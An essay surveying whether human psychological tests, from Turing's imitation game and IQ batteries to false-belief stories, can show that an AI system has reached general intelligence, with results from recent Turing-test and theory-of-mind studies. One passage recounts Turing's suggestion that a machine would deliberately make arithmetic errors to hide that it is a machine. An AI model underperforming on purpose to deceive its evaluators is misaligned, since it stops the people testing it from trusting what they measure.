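# Can tests from human cognitive psychology mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence?

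## The Turing test and the idea of a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system that clearly exceeds the best humans across virtually all of them. Neither definition includes a way to tell when a machine has met it, and researchers have proposed many tests for this since 1950. Many of the proposals come from psychology, which already had a large stock of tasks for measuring how well people remember, reason and understand one another. Some are threshold tests, which set a score at which a system counts as having reached the milestone.

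People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, gives several definitions. On the broadest one, an AGI can do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of the field, most researchers dropped physical tasks from the definition and kept whatever a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have narrowed this to most of the "economically valuable" computer work. Others require flexible reasoning and autonomy on tasks that nobody specified in advance. Software that did most of the world's paid desk work but couldn't make coffee would be AGI by the economic definition but not by the broadest one.

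It is also unclear how good an AGI has to be. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, is judging much the same machines but thinks even today's don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that when executives of Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold.

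### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with a game. He thought that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. Later in the paper he called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

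In Turing's original game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. His standard is therefore the interrogator's error rate when both players are human. In most later versions, there is no game between a man and a woman, and a judge tries to tell a human from a machine pretending to be one.

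Typing hides voices and bodies but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. His imagined witness takes half a minute to answer the sum and gives 105621 instead of 105721. Turing may have intended the error, as he argued later in the paper that a machine playing the game well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

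Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. This figure, the test's best-known number, was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not a pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a newer variant of the game, rightly distinguishes the prediction from the test's criterion.

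Turing defended the imitation game as a test of thought by arguing that we already rely on something like it. In an oral examination, the examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing saw no reason to reject the same method for machines.

### From a task to general intelligence

Underneath Turing's game, and underneath every later proposal to give machines a test made for people, lies an inference that goes roughly like this:

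1. In people, doing the task requires a certain ability.
2. The machine does the task.
3. So the machine has the ability.
4. That ability is general intelligence, or is a good sign of it.

Each line can fail.

People can sometimes complete a task without the ability it is meant to test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones plays brilliant chess using a trick he learned from a comic book. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam made up of long English word problems has poor construct validity for a pupil who is still learning English, because much of what it measures is the pupil's English.

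A machine may score well on a test without doing the task that people do. One cause is contamination, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, which take professional mathematicians hours. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its test data while developing the model, and Science News cautioned that this may explain part of the success. A score also needs a human baseline, the performance of a described sample of people on the same task under stated conditions. *Who are you?* recounts a Turing test in which GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games. People passed as human in 66% of theirs, so the model fell short, but by less than it would seem if one assumed that people always pass.

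Even when a machine passes a test legitimately, its score may not mean what the same score would mean for a person. The test would then lack measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in two populations. Multiplying long numbers quickly and correctly suggests that a child has a good grasp of arithmetic, but a pocket calculator can do it without understanding anything. Turing noticed the reverse problem. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate sums, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think.

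The last step, from one ability to general intelligence, depends on how closely abilities are correlated. A person who does very well at one hard intellectual task is usually at least passable at many others, so a single result is strong evidence of general ability. Language models' abilities have been far more uneven than a typical person's. Models that answered doctoral-level science questions also miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". In one respect, though, abilities may be more closely linked in models than in people. People with brain damage can lose their language and still play chess or do mathematics, which suggests that language is a distinct faculty in humans. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, fluent conversation is better evidence of general ability in a model than in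 a person.

### Sufficient tests, necessary tests and indicators

A system that passes a sufficient test has reached the milestone, and a system that fails a necessary test has not. Swimming the English Channel is a sufficient test of being able to swim, but not a necessary one, since most swimmers would fail it. Staying afloat for a minute is a necessary test of being a strong swimmer, but far from sufficient. Many tests are neither and are only graded indicators, where a higher score makes it somewhat more likely that the system has reached the milestone.

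Turing claimed only that playing the imitation game well was sufficient to show thinking. He granted that a machine might do something which "ought to be described as thinking" in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game, and he called this objection a very strong one. He replied that the objection would not matter if a machine did play well. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also reads him as holding that only a pass counts as evidence, because a machine may fail for reasons irrelevant to intelligence.

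But sufficiency is a strong claim, and according to lecture slides on the philosophy of mind from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), it confuses having excellent evidence that something is true with its being true. Smoke is excellent evidence of fire, but a smoke machine can produce it without one. Similarly, someone could treat a pass in the imitation game as very strong evidence of thought and still allow that a thoughtless machine, such as the one Block set out to describe, might pass.

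### The table of stored replies

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because there are finitely many words and the time is limited. In a thought experiment, a large team goes through all of these conversations and stores on tape each one in which the second party's replies are sensible, like those Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

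This machine gives a sensible reply to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that exact exchange and written it down. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He did not require that process to be human. He thought Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as we are, and he excluded only processing as poor as the table's.

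The obvious complaint is size. Block worked through a version of it himself. Suppose there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, of which 10¹⁵ make sense, and suppose an hour's test takes a hundred of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted with more care. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and still found about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom. For fifty exchanges McDermott put the table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Multiplying out his own figures gives something nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, which hardly improves matters.)

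Block answered that the table need only be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, reply that Turing never offered a definition and needed only the claim that, in the actual world, anything that plays the game well thinks. McDermott also objects that a program could in principle generate the table from a working computer model of a mind, in which case it is far from obvious that the table as a whole would lack whatever intelligence the model had.

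For anyone who wants a practical threshold, the reply from size seems right, at least for open-ended conversation, because nobody could build a table as large as Block's. The reply gives much less protection to a test with a fixed list of questions, since a table of answers to a sixty-item reasoning test needs only sixty rows. Language models are not lookup tables, and they respond to sentences that nobody has typed before, but they retain a great deal of their training text. Block wrote that the whole point of his machine was "to substitute memory for intelligence", and contamination of the training text with test items can raise a model's score in the same way.

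### Machines that passed

For a long time nobody had to decide what a pass would mean, because no system came close under controlled conditions. Then *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two randomised, pre-registered experiments, one with students at the University of California San Diego and one with people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted in two windows at once for five minutes, with a person in one and an AI system in the other, and then had to say which was the person. A revised version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in May 2026 and added a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

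The researchers gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test. The persona version added a character to play: a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords and turns them into questions, so if someone mentions their father, it asks them to say more about him. The five-minute figures below come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and the fifteen-minute figures come from Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

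| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5 | persona | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | plain | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | its own fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 21% | not run |

Since the judge had to choose one of the two, a machine that nobody can tell from a person should score about 50%. LLaMa with the persona did that. GPT-4.5 did better, and judges in its games picked the real human only 27% of the time. GPT-5's lead over 50% was only marginally significant, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), but a machine doesn't need to score above 50% to pass.

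Three systems passed, but this settled very little, partly because the verdict depends on the threshold. If the pass mark is Turing's forecast, a machine has to fool the judge 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that mark even without the persona, while ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, missed it by seven points. At 50%, the same two models passed only with the persona. GPT-4.5's score in the table doubles with the persona, though the underlying model, and presumably its general intelligence, is the same. ELIZA also finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o, although that comparison is unfair because GPT-4o never got the persona. No sensible measure of intelligence would depend so much on instructions to play a character.

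The judges' behaviour explains a good deal of this. Most made small talk, and only 12%, according to Popular AI, tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Half of the reasons the judges gave for their verdicts concerned writing style or the flow of the conversation. Typing errors and gaps in knowledge made a witness look human. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI assistant. Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's report, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". If it was supposed to measure intelligence, it lacks construct validity. It also cannot serve as a test for superintelligence, because a machine that showed everything it could do would lose the game.

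A pass in one setting also doesn't reliably carry over to others. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. But in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told humans from AI agents with 72% accuracy, and they did best against the largest model. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech, and in its English-language part, judges took the most convincing system for human 37.8% of the time, against 86.7% for human speakers. These experiments used different models and rules, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

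A defender of Turing could fairly say that five minutes of chat with a student is a weak version of the test he had in mind, and that a hostile expert with a whole afternoon would learn much more. That may well be right, but the result would then depend even more on who asks the questions. A standard psychological test removes that dependence by fixing the questions in advance, but this also leaves a machine fewer answers to memorise in order to pass.

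## IQ tests and test batteries for machines before large language models

In the early 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, the first program to solve problems from an intelligence test. It had no stored answers. The problems had the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?", with five line drawings to choose from. Evans chose them partly because college admissions tests used them as a measure of intelligence (Evans, 1964, *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*).

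In one item, figure A shows a dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle. In figure B the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a dot above a different shape with a Z inside it. ANALOGY first splits each drawing into shapes. It then works out which shapes lie inside, above or to the left of others, and which match after rotation, resizing or reflection. Next it writes a rule that turns A into B, here roughly "remove the dot and move the inner shape out to the left". It loosens this rule just enough to also turn C into one of the five answers. If several answers fit, it picks the one whose rule has kept the most detail. For this item it chose the drawing with the Z on the left, as did everyone Evans consulted.

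Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test with known human scores, but he estimated that it could solve between 15 and 20 items on a 30-item test. The median for college-bound students rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. By that estimate, the 1964 program would have scored about as well as a college-bound high school student. A person had to enter every drawing as a list of coordinates, but that wasn't essential. Tomai, Lovett and colleagues, in *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, later solved the same kind of problem from hand-drawn sketches, using mostly general-purpose software. A more serious limitation was that ANALOGY could solve only geometric analogy problems.

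### Psychometric AI

Using more tests might make the assessment less narrow. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) initially proposed that being intelligent simply means doing very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have validated. They soon revised this, proposing a field called Psychometric AI that would build systems capable of "at least solid performance" on every validated test of mental ability, including tests of artistic creativity and mechanical skill.

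Bringsjord and Schimanski were answering an old objection that a machine would need special preparation for every task in an IQ test and couldn't understand the instructions without it. They granted this for tests made up only of geometric analogies. But in one section of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, the examiner asks conversational questions, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. The Torrance test of creative thinking asks for unusual uses for tin cans. A system that could handle all of this would need fairly broad abilities. They also thought a battery of tests made a better engineering goal than the Turing test, on which nobody had made real progress. They noted that no program at a conference in 2000 had conversed better than a toddler.

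Their own example was PERI, a robot with a camera, a mechanical arm and a gripper. It had mastered Block Design, a part of the Wechsler test in which people arrange coloured blocks to copy a pattern. PERI divided the target picture into pieces and searched for a block face to match each one. It worked out the solution in under a second and then assembled it. It needed a few seconds for a harder commercial puzzle that might take a clever person up to half an hour. In a person, a fast solution suggests good spatial reasoning, but PERI's speed mainly shows that a computer can search through the faces of a few blocks quickly.

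Bringsjord and Schimanski expected that an agent able to pass the established tests would also be capable of many other impressive things. PERI gives little support for this, because its builders worked on the Wechsler test one section at a time. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the danger the "big switch", in which a small program recognises the type of problem and passes it to a routine that can solve only that type. They surveyed about thirty programs, from ANALOGY to the 2010s, and found that very few attempted more than one kind of test.

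### A short program with an average IQ

Also in 2003, two computer scientists at Monash University built a small version of the big switch and gave it IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of Perl code. The program looks for keywords to identify the type of question. If it finds "what", "sequence" and a row of digits, it treats the question as a number series and tries common patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before it. It solves word puzzles by brute force. Asked to find two letters that end the first word and begin the second in "wi..nt", it searches a word list until something fits, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

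The program had no routine for matrices, codes, directions, pictures or odd-one-out questions. For each such question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score from guessing.

| Test | Program's score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |
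| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The average somewhat overstates the program's ability, because Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a format it could read, and understanding a question is part of what a person has to do. The spread of its scores, from 59 to 112.5, is also odd. Sanghi and Dowe remarked that a program should ideally not be specific to one test, since it would be rather abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another. Their program did well on mathematical questions and badly on those that required general knowledge or language.

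Still, this is a very clear case of a good score without the ability the test is meant to measure. A person continuing the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 has to find a rule they haven't been told (each term is the sum of the previous two, plus two), while the program only needs the rule to be on its list. Such an item can therefore have good construct validity for people but almost none for this program.

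The implications for other tests are less clear. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy called the result a reductio of the particular tests, but saw no problem with testing machines with a battery in general. The program had not taken the Wechsler test, and they expected it to do badly there because of the language. Sanghi and Dowe blamed the format of IQ tests. An IQ examiner needs little intelligence to go through a list of questions with known answers, whereas the interrogator in Turing's game can use each reply to choose the next question.

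### Detterman's challenge and the reply

IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. In response, the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in "A challenge to Watson" that human intelligence tests were a better way to measure computers than quiz shows. He offered to put together a unique battery of tests with the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research, and to give Watson an IQ score.

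The challenge had two levels. On the first, the programmers would know which types of test to expect. On the second they would not, and only a computer that passed at this level "could be said to be truly intelligent". The second level is a sensible precaution because it would stop programmers from preparing a separate routine for each type of question. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up his challenge soon.

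Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody had already taken it up. The Perl program was an undergraduate project, a quarter of a semester's work, and had passed tests it had not seen beforehand. With Watson's budget, they thought, the program would probably excel at a very wide range of IQ tests, but nobody would call it intelligent.

They admitted that psychologists could easily devise a battery that the average person passes and the Perl program fails. But programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would need a harder battery. Websites face the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Designers choose these puzzles because current machines fail them, and nobody thinks that solving them measures intelligence. IQ items chosen for the same reason would have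 no particular connection with intelligence either.

This reply works better against Detterman's fifth battery than against his first. The tests given to the Perl program were new, but their question types were familiar, and Sanghi and Dowe wrote that it would fail a non-standard test. So it hadn't come near the second level. A machine that passed a new and varied battery, with no human retyping the questions, would be far more impressive. But if the psychologists kept only the items that machines failed, a later pass would mostly show that programmers had fixed the weaknesses those items had exposed.

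Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had a deeper objection, which applies even to a new battery. IQ tests leave out important parts of intelligence that almost all humans share, because the tests are designed to tell people apart and a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't help with that. A medical school's entrance exam, for example, doesn't check whether applicants can recognise a face or find their way around a building. The examiner can safely assume that human applicants have these abilities, but a machine may score highly without them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out that some of the missing abilities do appear in tests for small children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals.

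Their other argument is that the statistics used to judge tests for people don't carry over to machines. Psychologists summarise the correlation between people's mental abilities with a common factor called *g*, and they judge a test partly by its *g* loading, its correlation with that factor. But a correlation requires a population, and there is no natural population of machines. A programmer can write a program that fails the items people find easy and solves the ones they find hard, so "easy" and "hard" lose their usual meaning. Completing a series has a very high *g* loading in people, yet the Perl program did it well, while machines were failing to read distorted text, which presumably has a very low loading. Measurement invariance therefore fails in both directions. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) likewise concludes that AGI researchers can't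 safely rely on the psychometric concept of general intelligence.

Neither side considered chess or quiz shows good milestones, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that some human IQ tests were much better than anything AI researchers had produced. Their only objection was that such tests could not be the final answer for machines.

### The Cognitive Decathlon

A few years earlier, Shane Mueller and colleagues had designed a battery of tests, including the Cognitive Decathlon, around things that nearly everyone can do. The tests were for Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA wanted agents with a brain-like organisation that could learn and be taught as people are.

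In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), Mueller presented the decathlon as an adaptation of Turing's idea. On this account, a Turing test checks whether a machine's behaviour in some domain is indistinguishable from a human's, and the designer can choose the domain, how closely the machine must match the human, and which human to use for comparison. Mueller replaced conversation with seeing, moving, remembering and learning words, in a robot or a simulated body, and chose a typical two-year-old as the target.

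Despite its name, the decathlon had more than twenty tasks, in six groups:

- **Vision:** decide whether two objects are the same although one has been turned round.
- **Search and navigation:** find a hidden light, or visit every light in a room by a short route.
- **Manual control and learning:** copy an instructor's hand movements, or work out what the instructor was trying to achieve with a remote-controlled device and do the same.
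- **Knowledge:** remember whether a certain arrangement of objects appeared in this room before.
- **Language:** learn a noun, adjective, preposition or verb from examples and apply it to new objects or events.
- **Simple motor control:** follow a moving object with the eyes, or reach for a target.

Mueller distinguished several grades of match with human data. Competence requires the agent to do at least as well as its target. Resemblance also requires it to show the same broad pattern of errors and response times. A stricter grade requires that nobody could pick out the agent's results from a set of human ones, and the strictest requires that repeated runs reproduce the whole spread of human results. The decathlon was to start with competence and move on to resemblance. For example, people planning a route through many points typically choose a path about 5% longer than the shortest one,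 and their solution time grows roughly in line with the number of points. An agent would earn credit mainly for reaching all the lights, and secondarily for showing this pattern.

Mueller had good reasons to want human-like errors. An agent that stands in for a human opponent in training should fail the way a human does, and similar errors are some evidence of a similar internal organisation. But a threshold for AGI should measure competence rather than resemblance to people. Resemblance has the same problem as the imitation game, because an agent that instantly found the perfect route would match people less well. Even as a measure of competence, matching a two-year-old could at most be a necessary test for AGI, and only under definitions that require a body.

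DARPA had wanted to avoid tests that a contestant could pass with "cheap tricks", and Simpson and Twardy met this problem when they looked for tasks to add. In one candidate task, the subject sees a series of numbers and compares each new number with an earlier one. This tests working memory in people, but a special-purpose program can pass by keeping a list. Simpson and Twardy suggested that organisers might have to bar some systems because of their architecture, unless a program that gamed one test would reliably fail another. Barring systems on those grounds would concede Block's point that behaviour alone isn't enough.

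No agent ever took the decathlon. DARPA paid only for the design phase, and *The Cognitive Decathlon* (Mueller, 2010) reports that the agency cancelled the programme before anyone could implement the tests. Mueller did make many of the tests available in PEBL, a software package for running psychology experiments.

### An unlimited test and a roadmap

Selmer Bringsjord, a proponent of Psychometric AI, later tried to rule out special preparation altogether. He and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room, named after the Swiss child psychologist Jean Piaget and the television hero who improvises his way out of trouble. The room contains a fixed set of ingredients, which the agent knows beforehand. Bringsjord and Licato count the agent as generally intelligent if and only if it can pass any test that an examiner could construct from those ingredients.

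Requiring a machine to pass "any" test rules out the big switch, since nobody can write a routine for every possible test. But no finite number of trials could establish a pass, and the standard may be too high for people as well. If the ingredients include pencil and paper, for example, an examiner could set an unsolved problem in mathematics. The room therefore makes more sense as a source of surprise tests than as a threshold for general intelligence.

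Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) were more modest in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. They doubted that anyone could develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure, because human intelligence is so varied. Their goal came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who had asked for a system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. They placed seven scenarios as milestones between birth and this goal, ordered by how much human cognitive development each requires. According to Adjodah and Hadley's *Measuring the Progress of AI*, these include learning to play video games in general, preschool, reading comprehension, understanding stories and scenes, school and finally employment.

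Adams and colleagues required an agent to do more than pass a scenario. It also had to take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, and it should not be able to rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Watson failed the reprogramming condition. They wrote that to move it from quiz questions to insurance, engineers would have to do the equivalent of brain surgery on a person who faces a new sort of task.

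The employment scenario has little trouble with construct validity because it uses the work itself as the test. But it would be extremely slow and expensive to run, and by the time a system had learned thousands of jobs, hardly anyone would need a test to recognize its general intelligence. The earlier milestones would be more useful as warnings, but relying on them assumes that machines develop abilities in roughly the same order as humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Such a system could pass the school milestones before the preschool ones, so its position on the roadmap would be a poor guide to its other abilities.

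### Tests without human tasks

If human tests take too much for granted, one could try to define intelligence without reference to humans. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the C-test, a set of sequences to complete, much like those in IQ tests. They measured each item's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, so they didn't need to test people to find out which items were hard. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ test results, but the Perl program then did slightly better than humans. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called this a "fatal torpedo" for the research plan.

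Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further in 2007 and defined intelligence over every computable environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing actions based on everything observed so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to every action with a new observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed a fixed limit, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

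The definition puts a rat, a person and a chess program on one scale, and a specialist scores poorly because it earns little reward in most environments. But nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Adjodah and Hadley mention an objection from the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel that not all intelligent systems explicitly seek rewards. The formula also contains no threshold, so one would first have to find the human value of $\Upsilon$, which would again require a sample of people.

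Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn this idea into a usable test in 2010. Their anytime test generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of any level and speed. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Memorising answers doesn't help, because the environments are new. The test also appears in the AGI Society's 2026 table of proposed tests.

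Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reported that, in early trials, some simple algorithms could score better than humans on a diverse set of randomly generated tasks that were unknown in advance. A more plausible explanation than superior intelligence is that random environments contain too little of what human intelligence is good at handling, such as physical objects, other people and language. François Chollet later proposed a measure based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is another attempt to avoid rewarding built-in solutions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected that developing a new generation of intelligence tests for machines would take several decades and a great many researchers.

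## False-belief stories and the question of what a pass shows

IQ tests leave out some widely shared abilities, including theory of mind, which lets us work out what other people believe, want and intend. Psychologists test it in children with short stories about someone who has a false belief, and researchers now give the same kind of story to language models.

In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child hearing the story is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the marble move. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. In another classic version, a crayon box turns out to contain sweets, and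 the child has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

Children start to pass false-belief tests at about the age of four. Psychologists treat this as a milestone because the child seems to have grasped that people act on what they believe even when it isn't true, a general insight that should also help with lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. The exact age is disputed, though. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that some younger children who fail the usual task show signs of the ability when the task makes fewer other demands on them.

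### Kosinski's forty tasks

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted the paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of his forty false-belief tasks, roughly as many as three-and-a-half-year-olds solve, and a later version solved 90%. Nobody had trained the models to do this. Kosinski suggested that they acquired the ability as a byproduct of learning to predict text, because text often describes people with differing beliefs.

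Kosinski made the test much stricter after comments from reviewers. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), appeared in *PNAS* in 2024. In one of its tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside, so she should expect chocolate. In three control stories, Sam has no false belief, because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or she believes a cousin who phones to tell her about the popcorn. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make eight. After each story, the model had to complete one sentence about what was really in the bag and another about what Sam believed. It solved the task only if it got all sixteen completions right.

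A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021. The data could not have included these particular stories, though it surely included others like them.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3.5-turbo and davinci-003 each solved 20%, below the average for three-year-olds, and the smaller and older models solved none. Davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, had scored 90% in the first version, but its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. Many of its earlier successes therefore probably came from something like a tendency to treat the character as mistaken, which is enough to pass a test made up only of false beliefs.

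The comparison with children is rough because no child took these tasks. The children's figures come from a meta-analysis of 178 studies, most of which would have scored answers more leniently. Someone who got each completion right 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, would solve only about 72% of the tasks under Kosinski's rule. If anything, the comparison understated GPT-4's performance relative to children's.

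Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on his two types of task, misleading labels and moved objects, and took this as a sign of a single underlying ability. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because most of the eleven models belonged to one family and differed greatly in size, and almost any two skills that improve with size would correlate in such a group.

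### Ullman's altered stories

Later in February 2023, Ullman changed small details in two of Kosinski's original stories for *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one variation, the bag is made of "transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. But davinci-003 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%.

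The answer also depended on the wording. When the last sentence was about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn, at 58%. Ullman had at first reported chocolate here too, but traced the mistake to an accidental double space in the prompt. If an extra space can change the model's answer, the model is probably not working out Sam's belief from what she can see.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to say it has learned multiplication with 99% success, because the failure suggests it has memorised a table.

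Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model succeeds. He also thought a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, much as poor children once failed an intelligence test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this. They changed the story a little at a time and concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

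That explanation doesn't cover all of Ullman's variations. In one, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the false label herself, and davinci-003 still predicts that she believes it contains chocolate. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model predicts that he thinks the cat is in the basket. Neither story requires knowledge of transparent plastic. Ullman seems to have been right about this model, and its 20% score on Kosinski's own controls also suggests this.

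### People fail some alterations too

Ullman called the alterations trivial and assumed that people would have no trouble with them. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Both people and models were close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The researchers then gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations.

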